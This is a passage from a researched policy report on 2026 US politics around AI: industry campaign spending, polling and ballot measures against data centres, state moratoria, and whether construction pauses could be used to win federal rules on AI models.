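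Other big donors did poorly on the same night as the industry. Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*). Leading the Future might have done just as badly if its money had come from oil companies, because it supported Republicans in close races in a very bad year for them.

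Earlier primaries are a little more informative because both candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties cannot explain the result. The AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois in March and mostly lost, according to Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (2026). But Leading the Future claimed victories in Illinois, North Carolina and Texas.

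### How researchers could measure the effect

A handful of races cannot isolate the effect of AI policy on the results, because the networks chose where to spend and the candidates chose what to say. A network that backs favourites will look more effective than one that backs struggling allies, even if their advertisements work equally well. Candidates who criticise AI companies may also be bolder or better at campaigning than those who don't.

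Researchers could test whether a candidate's position on AI regulation affects votes by choosing at random who hears about it. Before a state election, they could pick half the precincts in several districts and send every household there an accurate leaflet on how the candidates had voted on an AI bill. Households in the other precincts would get a leaflet on a different subject. If the official count showed that candidates who had supported the bill did better in the first group, the AI leaflet would be the likely reason.

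The experiment would need to interview about 39,000 voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's support. Using precinct vote counts instead would cost less, and results from previous elections would make the comparison more precise, but researchers would still need hundreds of precincts.

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect would usually be small. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Most voters already knew which party they preferred. Campaigns could persuade people more easily in primaries. They also had some success in general elections when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign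 sought out persuadable voters. Supporting data centres in 2026 might count as such a view, but opposing a bill on safety audits probably would not, because few voters have heard of such bills.

A cheaper method is to run a conjoint experiment like the one in seven countries, but with invented candidates who differ in party and AI policy. This would show whether voters like a policy enough to cross party lines for it. But it would exaggerate the policy's effect in a real election, where many voters never learn what the candidates think about AI.

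### What legislators have concluded

Many legislators seem to have decided, without waiting for experiments, that opposing the AI industry is politically safe or even helpful. PYMNTS, summarising a Politico report from September, says that state lawmakers increasingly see it as an electoral advantage. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group funded partly by Andreessen's firm, agreed that lawmakers had become keener on the issue as polls showed more support for regulation. Their belief could lead to new laws even if AI changed hardly any votes in 2026, because legislators act on what might happen at the next election.

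The belief could also fade, because Leading the Future still has money and defeating one prominent supporter of AI rules in 2028 might make others cautious again. For now, some of the group's natural allies doubt its strategy, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Utah, Fiefia plans to revive a broad bill on AI and children's safety that he abandoned under pressure from the White House and the industry.

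## What laws has opposition to data centres produced?

By August 2026 more than 530 American counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres, according to Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the energy news site Heatmap. New York had paused state environmental permits for the largest ones, and Texas had paused connecting them to the electricity grid. Most of the new rules came from city councils and county boards, which control land use, and none came from Congress.

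### How quickly opinion changed

Heatmap has asked Americans four times whether they would support or oppose a new data centre near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and 71% in May, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. By August it had reached 75%, and strong support had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The last poll covered 2,045 registered voters and had a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a rise of 33 points.

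Voters in both parties now oppose nearby data centres. In August 2026 opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. The gap was 63 points among rural voters, which matters to developers because large data centres need a lot of open land.

How strongly people feel is less clear. More than 60% of Heatmap's respondents said they would strongly oppose a data centre, but only 45% did in a Decision Desk poll that TechRadar reports. Overall opposition in that poll was 69%, almost as high as in Heatmap's. Both figures for strong opposition may overstate the feeling, because saying "strongly" to a pollster takes no effort.

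The number of local campaigns is better evidence that people will act. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, found at least 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025. It found 396 at the end of that year and 833 by the end of March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports. Growth then almost stopped, with 843 groups in the second quarter. Some of the earlier increase may have come from searching more widely, since the first count covered only 28 states. The groups also differ greatly in size. A few neighbours with a social media page count as one group, and so does a local chapter of the Sierra Club, a national environmental organisation.

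### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the developer is still seeking approval but a lawsuit, a longer review or a campaign has disrupted the timetable.

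In the roughly two years to March 2025, opponents blocked $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion. In 2025 alone, they blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. The total for the first quarter of 2026 was about $130 billion, across 75 projects. In the second quarter it fell to $68 billion, across 45 projects, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

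These totals are easy to misread because a few very large projects dominate them. One development in Prince William County, Virginia, accounts for $24.7 billion of the first $46 billion in delays. One project in Arizona accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the $14 billion still counts as blocked. A $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, counts as delayed even though the county has approved it.

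Counting projects avoids some of these problems, but it still mixes cancelled projects with delayed ones. Heatmap counted roughly 25 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, a third of the 75 projects Data Center Watch counted. If the two lists overlap, most of the 75 could still go ahead.

Local opposition is also rarely the only reason for a delay, as Data Center Watch itself warns. Gordon Dolven of the property company CBRE told Construction Owners that the main cause of construction delays was still power and electrical equipment. Many announced projects weren't progressing anyway. At the end of 2025, only 33% of disclosed planned capacity was under active development, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis summarised by the American Public Power Association.

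Data centre construction has continued to grow nationally. Investment in US data centres rose to about $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources, which expects companies to start building 2,441 data centres between 2026 and 2028. But new proposals will probably now face strong opposition. Opponents disrupted 45 projects in the second quarter, equal to more than half the number of large developments that Data Center Watch started tracking in that period.

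### How a local fight becomes a rule

Disputes often begin when a developer asks to rezone land, which means changing the uses that local law allows there. A planning commission usually holds a public hearing and advises an elected council, which makes the decision and can ignore the advice. In 2024 the council in Fort Worth, Texas, approved zoning for a $750 million data centre two months after its zoning commission voted against it.

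If enough residents object to a data centre, the town council may adopt a moratorium while officials write permanent rules. Those rules go into the zoning code and can limit noise and water use, keep data centres away from houses, or ban them from the whole town. Residents who still object can sometimes force a public vote, and state legislators may take up the issue if many towns have the same dispute. A town can skip any of these steps or take them in a different order.

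Opponents of a data centre in Wilmington, a small city in Ohio, needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum. A developer wanted to build a $6 billion data centre there, and the city rezoned four parcels of land from rural residential to light industrial. Opponents formed Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development and petitioned for a public vote on whether the rezoning should stand. The number of signatures required was 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the group filed 1,529 signatures on 20 March 2026.

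In November, Wilmington's voters rejected the rezoning of all four parcels, which was enough to keep a data centre off the land. Opponents did not need to replace the council or persuade anyone in state government. But the vote did not ban data centres from the rest of the city.

Other towns have restricted data centres without a public vote. In Peculiar, Missouri, residents organised as "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" to oppose a proposed $1.5 billion data centre. The city's aldermen sent the proposal back to planners in August 2024, and by October the city was removing data centres from its zoning code, which ended the project.

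In August 2026, Marshalltown, Iowa, imposed a four-month moratorium on data centre applications while officials drafted zoning rules. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the council debated the draft for more than three hours on 9 November and returned part of it to the planning commission. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5.

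Some governments now act before any developer applies to build. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the midterms, although it had no applications for one. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several more, including an 18-month pause in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. A company that might have paid for lawyers and advertisements to defend a project has less reason to fight a rule where it has no plans to build.

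Petitions can fail for lack of signatures or on legal grounds. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition because it left out the legal descriptions of the properties. But in Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data centre rules were too weak got enough support that the council repealed the rules to avoid a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could then re-enact them at its next meeting.

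### What voters decided in 2026

Voters chose tighter control of data centres in 46 of the 47 local measures they had decided by 4 November 2026. Reports of "40 out of 41" refer only to the measures on election day. Voters had decided the other six earlier in the year, all in favour of tighter control. Another three votes were due in December.

Voters in some places approved a restriction, while voters in others rejected a proposal that would have helped a developer. The table groups the 40 election-day results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

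| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning, public-vote or financial conditions | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a new permitted use or terms for talks with a developer | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |

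Seventeen of the 40 votes resulted in bans of some kind, while nine had no legal force. Ohio held 21 of the votes, four of them in Wilmington, and a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many communities there draft their measures, according to *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026). Opponents of data centres lost only one vote, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

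Some measures still allow data centres to be built if voters approve them in a later vote. In Grove City, Ohio, a development now needs voters' approval if it would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water daily.

A record of 46 out of 47 overstates how united the country is, because towns with angry residents are more likely to hold a vote. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. But the distortion may be small, since Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests opposed development, almost the same as the 75% in Heatmap's national poll. Support for AI safety rules is just as high in polls, but hardly anyone has been able to vote on them directly.

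### What state governments have done

State legislators have proposed far more bills on data centres than they have passed. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts 473 bills in the 2026 legislatures, apparently including 43 in Congress. By the end of July, states had enacted or adopted 47 of them. Of these, only 16 imposed new regulations on data centres, about 3% of the 473. Another nine cut incentives, and twelve involved collecting data or commissioning a study.

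The bills show a change in what legislators want. In an earlier set of 308 bills, about a third offered data centres new or larger incentives, such as tax breaks. In the 2026 set, only 11% did, and almost 90% were meant to investigate or reduce the problems that data centres cause. But Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much.

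Legislators in about a dozen states proposed statewide moratoria on data centre construction. New Hampshire's would have lasted a year, and Oklahoma's would have lasted until November 2029. The legislatures of Maine and New York each passed a moratorium bill, but neither bill had become law by late August.

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have paused approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She said a moratorium was reasonable but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill and wanted the investment. MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures as another way to regulate data centres.

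New York paused permits for large data centres by executive order. The legislature had passed a bill with a one-year moratorium in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order of 14 July stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for up to a year while it studies the effects of data centres. It covers sites above 50 megawatts (The Real Deal, 2026, *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction*). Projects can continue if the department had already accepted their applications as complete. The order is narrower than a ban on construction, and a governor can withdraw it without the legislature's approval.

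In the summer of 2026, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects. The pause restricts access to electricity rather than land or environmental permits, so a data centre that generated all its own power might avoid it. State action matters more in Texas because counties there have almost no zoning powers, so opponents who live outside a city can't do what Wilmington's residents did. Jefferson's city council unanimously passed a resolution opposing data centres that August, but mainly used it to ask for further study of their effects.

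### The case for building

Developers and many local officials want data centres for the tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, got 31% of its revenue from them, according to a 2024 study by JLARC, the research agency of Virginia's legislature. A county can use that money to fund schools or keep other taxes down. Data centres also bring few new residents who need schools.

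The argument is strongest in places that have lost a large employer. General Motors made vehicles in Janesville, Wisconsin, from 1919 to 2008, and the city now owns the empty site. In early 2026 the council was considering an $8 billion campus of 11 data centres there, according to Ballotpedia News. In November, Janesville's voters decided that any project on the site costing more than $450 million would need their approval, so the council could no longer approve the campus on its own.

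Construction unions generally support data centres because their members build them. JLARC found that a typical Virginia data centre employed about 1,500 people on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it opened. An electrician who can move from one project to the next may therefore benefit much more than someone who lives beside a finished building.

Business groups also worry that restrictions will drive investment elsewhere. Several warned that Hochul's pause could hurt New York (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). In Ohio, manufacturers opposed a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. Lindsey Short, who works on energy for their association, said the state should not "slam the door" on the industry but accepted that the public's frustration had real causes (Ohio Manufacturers'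 Association, 2026, *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot*). President Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty.

The financial case for data centres is weaker for states than for counties. Counties collect property tax from data centres, while many states exempt the equipment inside from sales tax. NationofChange reports that Virginia gave up $1.6 billion in one year through data centre tax breaks and Georgia $2.5 billion. Some data centres would have gone to other states without the tax breaks, so the states did not necessarily lose the full amounts. But a project can still be a bad deal for the state that subsidises it, even if the county that approves it benefits.

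### Why residents can stop a building but not a model

A data centre often needs permission from officials whom its neighbours elect. The developer may need rezoning, a building permit, a water supply and a tax agreement, and opponents can win by stopping any one of these. In Congress, advocates of AI rules are in the developer's position, because their bill has to pass every stage and opponents can stop it at any one. No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases an AI model, so companies can release models if legislators do nothing, while a data centre that needs rezoning can't go ahead.

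Local elections are also small enough for a few hundred people to change the result. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported a data centre for Amazon. Under Olson's theory, neighbours also have a stronger reason to organise than supporters of AI rules do, because each neighbour could lose a lot from one project.

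Citizens could also try to regulate AI models by ballot measure in the 23 states that let them propose laws or constitutional amendments. But a measure would have to be statewide to have much effect on a developer. The campaign for Ohio's statewide data centre ban needed 413,487 valid signatures, about 370 times as many as the opponents in Wilmington needed.

A town can control land use only within its own boundaries. When Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium, but Google could still build in Hermantown.

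## Can anger at data centres be turned into rules for AI models?

Anger at data centres has so far led to rules about land, electricity and water, but hardly any about AI models. Most opponents give reasons that would apply to any building that used so much power and water. But their opposition gives legislators bargaining power, which a few members of Congress are trying to use to get much stricter AI rules.

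### What opponents object to

In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). About one in five mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs, and 16% mentioned pollution.

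AI came up less often. Gallup put 14% of opponents in a category for negative views of AI and 13% in one for specific concerns about it. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, points out that some people may be in both categories, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed 3,200 adults. When asked to explain their views in their own words, opponents of data centres most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". But when given a list of five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said they had considered all five.

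People answering an open question usually write the first thing that comes to mind. Someone who types "it will drain our wells" may also be afraid of losing their job to AI. A list reminds people of reasons they had forgotten and suggests ones they never had, and ticking another takes little effort. Nearly 80% of the people who supported a local data centre also said they had considered all five factors, so considering AI development can't always mean worrying about it. Open questions therefore probably miss some concern about AI, while lists exaggerate how much it matters.

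Many opponents of data centres might settle for something unrelated to AI. The Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% said it would take more than $1 million. People may behave differently when the money is real, but few who thought the data centre was a step towards human extinction would have named a price.

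Polls differ widely on how many people oppose data centres near their homes. Heatmap found 71% opposed in May 2026. That same month, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters and found 34% opposed and 38% in support, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Part of the gap may be because 28% of Milltown's respondents took neither side, while some polls push people to choose.

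Milltown also found that 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres and only 16% opposed one. At least 15% of voters must therefore want a pause without opposing a data centre near their own home. Axios suggests that a pause could force companies and politicians to answer questions about costs, water and who benefits. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that when voters gave reasons to oppose construction, 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the prospect that companies would keep most of the gains from AI. Shares that high suggest that people chose from a list. The 59% are concerned about AI, but their concern is who profits from it, which a safety test would not change.

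Only 8% of the data centre opponents in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that opposition to the buildings reflects wider anger about AI. But Bove cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many opponents may have one nearby without knowing it. And someone who has read alarming stories about water can oppose data centres from hundreds of miles away, whatever they think of AI.

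### Opposition rose while views of AI stayed the same

If fear of AI were driving opposition to data centres, the two should rise together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed people on both questions in early 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey covered 1,320 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

| Opinion | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
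|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21% | 14% |
| Expect AI to affect the country negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | Statistically the same | 68% |

The 12-point rise in local opposition was the largest change on any AI question in these surveys, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Negative expectations of AI fell slightly, but within the margin of error. Growing fear of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though existing unease about AI may have made people readier to believe bad news about data centres. Masley also gives AI roughly this secondary role.

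Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 29% expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60% of these heavy users opposed local data centres, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. If opposition depended mainly on people's opinion of AI, these last two figures should have been much further apart.

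The survey is also discouraging for advocates who hope that anger at data centres will spread to AI models, because opposition to the centres rose by 12 points while demand for regulation did not rise. But that demand was already high, at 68%, and the question did not measure how much people cared. Someone who has wanted more regulation for years might start to vote on the issue after a fight over a data centre, and would give the same answer in both surveys. The interviews also ended two months before that September's public warnings about AI.

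### Holding up construction to get AI rules

Anger that is mostly about the buildings could still lead to AI rules. Legislators could block construction until they get those rules. Data centre opponents and AI safety groups could campaign together. People who first noticed the buildings could start paying attention to the models. Voters could elect candidates because of their positions on data centres, and those candidates could then vote to regulate AI.

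The clearest attempt to use construction as a bargaining chip is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

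- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- new or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no government subsidy, and create union jobs with strong labour standards;
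- communities that a data centre would affect can approve or reject it.

One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Meanwhile, the commerce secretary would have to stop exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The demand for federal approval before release goes further than the main duties in the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies decide on most releases themselves. But the moratorium bill would not create an approval system. If it passed, developers could keep training and releasing models in their existing data centres with no new safety duties.

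The moratorium's power would come from changing what happens when Congress does nothing. Companies are now free to build, but the moratorium would keep construction frozen until Congress passed a law, and companies might accept AI rules to get that law.

Suppose AI rules would cost a developer $40 million a year, and a pause on data centre construction would cost it $300 million a year. Without a pause, the developer saves $40 million a year by defeating the rules. During a pause, it gains $260 million a year by accepting rules that end the pause. It would gain $300 million a year if Congress lifted the pause without the AI rules, and Congress could do that with an ordinary law, because one Congress can't bind the next.

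The company therefore has good reason to offer a cheaper concession, and many voters might accept one. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium that exempts projects if they don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and don't involve non-disclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. A company could meet all of these conditions and still release any model it liked. Newsweek also reports that President Trump would have signed a bill by Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, to make tech companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need. That could remove one of the most common complaints without restricting the models.

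Bernard found that opposition to AI itself motivates many activists but is "almost entirely absent" from state data centre bills. One reason may be that state and local governments have clear powers over land and utilities, so officials can respond more easily to complaints about noise than to fears about AI. In Congress, at least 13 of the 43 data centre bills referred to AI in their titles, though some of those bills were in favour of AI.

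A local government could try to make its contract with a data centre company depend on how the company behaves. *AI Regulation*, part of a data centre toolkit from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, recommends binding conditions that would let officials reject or cancel contracts with companies that fail to meet accountability measures. But the local government would need staff who could assess a frontier model, and the company could take its investment to another town.

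### How far the bill has got

Both versions of the moratorium bill are still in the committees that received them on the day they were introduced, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, as PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports. The House version began with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

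Its supporters became more hopeful after the midterms. On 17 November, current and newly elected House Democrats held a press conference outside the Capitol to demand a vote, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the most senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. His support could help the bill in a House that Democrats control. But its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, get 60 votes in the Senate, and then win over or override a president who wants more data centres.

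The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders called it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez lists surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. At the November press conference, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about costs, the grid, and dirty air and water. The variety of these reasons helps attract supporters, but some supporters might be satisfied long before Congress creates a system for approving AI models.

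### How much a pause would slow AI

A pause gives legislators little to bargain with if companies can build elsewhere. Masley thinks they usually can. A data centre for training models mainly needs power and empty land, and the United States has plenty of both. When one county refuses a project, others often compete for it. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* makes the same argument about states.

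Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or roughly 0.1% of a year. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centres elsewhere, so the real delay could be shorter.

A simple calculation shows how the delay could be so short, though its numbers are made up and don't come from Narayanan. Suppose the state would have received 2% of the country's new data centre capacity that year, companies would have used 10% of that capacity to develop new models, and half of AI progress depends on adding capacity. The delay is then the 8,760 hours in a year × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about nine hours.

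Displacement becomes harder as more states join in. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, accepts that data centres in Texas would serve AI as well as data centres in New York, but notes that Texas is now pausing them too. After the midterms, one estimate put 41% of planned capacity in states that backed a pause, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. If those states all banned construction for a year and companies built nothing elsewhere, the delay in the invented sum would rise to about seven and a half days. If companies would have used half of the lost capacity to develop models, it would be about 37 days. (The sum is less reliable for a ban this large, because companies would change their plans, and losing one major training site could matter more than losing many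 ordinary ones.)

It is uncertain whether companies would cut training or the public's use of existing models. Masley expects them to protect training, so the public would get slower and more expensive AI while the most capable models kept improving. MacCarthy and Klaus expect companies to cut training. They argue that scarce capacity would make new models more expensive to train and reduce each company's fear that a rival would pull ahead, while running existing models brings in the revenue. Both are predictions, and the answer may depend on how strongly each company believes that the next model will decide the race.

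MacCarthy and Klaus also think a slowdown might keep AI companies from building too much. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If that is right, some developers would lose little from a pause, so they would make few concessions to end it.

Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be a reasonable way to govern AI. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill combines a moratorium with export controls. However, it would allow exports to any country with comparable laws, while Masley wants controls that stop China from catching up.

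Even a national moratorium on building data centres would leave developers with the chips they already have. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, proposes that governments halt production of chips that can train AI and have manufacturers make chips that can only run approved models. This would regulate models through their hardware, but it would require a much more ambitious law than a construction ban. Few people who oppose a data centre near their home have probably thought about chip design.

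### Who might campaign together

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines, and conservative Republicans are, unusually, closer to Democrats on the issue than moderate Republicans are. One survey found that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

Many opponents of data centres also want AI regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 61% opposed local data centres and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 29% of adults must hold both opinions, and probably many more do. Since these people already think AI needs more regulation, AI safety groups would have to persuade them to spend time on it.

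A few politicians already work on both subjects. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a data centre moratorium in November 2026. Newsweek reports that he had also opened an investigation into OpenAI after an AI incident in July, and proposed a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to stop data centres from raising household electricity costs. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, has offered to support local moratoria. But the economist Matt Hasan warned in a Newsweek interview that a coalition that wants to hold companies accountable is different from one "prepared to halt construction nationally".

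The organised campaign for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is narrower than the opposition to data centres in polls. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the November press conference. Other groups campaigning for the bill include Demand Progress and People Power United, according to Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*. Conservatives in Kansas may dislike data centres as much as these groups do, but they could be reluctant to join a progressive campaign whose demands include union rules and wealth sharing.

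Those demands also show that keeping a coalition together takes something for each group. Unions, environmentalists, people worried about household bills and people worried about extinction each get a condition in the legislation. Each added condition makes the full set harder to satisfy, and a group has less reason to keep fighting once it has won its own. A resident who just wants a data centre to go elsewhere, for example, has what they want once the company moves it to the next county.

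### Whether attention spreads or runs out

Masley objects that a data centre moratorium could substitute for rules on AI models by satisfying the demand for action on AI. If one candidate wanted strict rules for models and another wanted to ban data centres, Masley fears that voters would consider the second candidate tougher on AI companies. A governor who paused construction could take credit for acting on AI, and a later bill on frontier models might seem unnecessary.

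Events in New York give this fear some support. Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025 and paused permits for large data centres seven months later, so she could tell voters that she had acted on both AI models and data centres. But the pause came second, so it can't have caused her to weaken the law.

Other politicians have treated data centre limits and rules for AI models as complementary. Micah Lasher, who won the Manhattan primary against Alex Bores, supported both the RAISE Act and a data centre moratorium. Krueger notes that Sanders followed the moratorium bill in September with a bill to ban superintelligence, written with Representative Greg Casar. But these politicians care about AI more than most of their colleagues do. Legislators who want to do something popular and then move on are more likely to limit data centres instead of regulating models.

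Researchers could test this with a survey experiment. They could tell a random half of respondents that their state had paused data centre construction, tell the other half nothing, and then ask everyone how important it was to pass a law on AI models. If the first group cared less, Masley would have a strong case.

Masley also worries that the backlash could lead people to see data centres as a huge waste and conclude that AI itself is useless. They would then find it hard to believe that AI could be powerful enough to be dangerous. Pressure to spread computing across smaller sites could also make dangerous training runs harder to find, since a few giant campuses are easy to see.

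False claims about water add to the problem. Masley criticises a New York Times headline about taps running dry after Meta built a data centre next door. He thinks most readers would blame the water the data centre uses to operate, but the article is about its construction. People also often claim, wrongly, that each AI prompt uses a bottle of water. Masley still accepts that some sites do real harm, and names xAI's data centre in Memphis as one of the worst.

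These mistakes matter for AI rules because companies can answer a complaint about water by correcting the facts or using less water. Bove reports that in mid-2026 Nvidia, Amazon and Google announced plans or technology that they said would greatly reduce water use in data centres. Supporters who joined over water might then leave, and any who felt misled might also distrust the campaign's warnings about AI.

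### A dispute about power

Another view is that disputes over data centres and over AI models are both about power. Brookings describes data centres as a proxy for what citizens think of AI, and says the real question is whether democratic institutions or a few companies will control AI. A resident who objects to a secret deal between a developer and the council wants a say in a decision that affects them, as does a voter who objects to a company releasing a risky model without asking anyone.

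Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that some opponents with no data centre nearby see stopping data centres as the way to stop AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First predicts that organised groups will shape whatever Congress does about AI. The argument also fits this prediction, because data centre opponents are already organised in hundreds of towns.

Masley doubts that resentment of big tech companies explains much of the opposition to data centres. In polls Masley cites, only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, though 22% strongly disapprove of Meta. Amazon's warehouses are among the country's most popular large buildings, which would be strange if people opposed data centres to punish the company. But people can enjoy a company's services and still think it has too much power. AI data centres also poll worse than ordinary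 ones, which suggests that some people oppose them because of the connection with AI, though their greater size may explain part of the gap.

The power argument probably applies to only a minority of opponents now, since so few mention AI or tech companies when they explain their opposition in their own words. It may work better for persuading the rest. Masley doubts that the anger is about AI, but thinks politicians could convince people that it always was. A campaign against secret deals and for local consent could lead fairly naturally to a demand for public control over AI models, and it wouldn't need to exaggerate how much water a data centre uses.

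### Candidates who won on data centres

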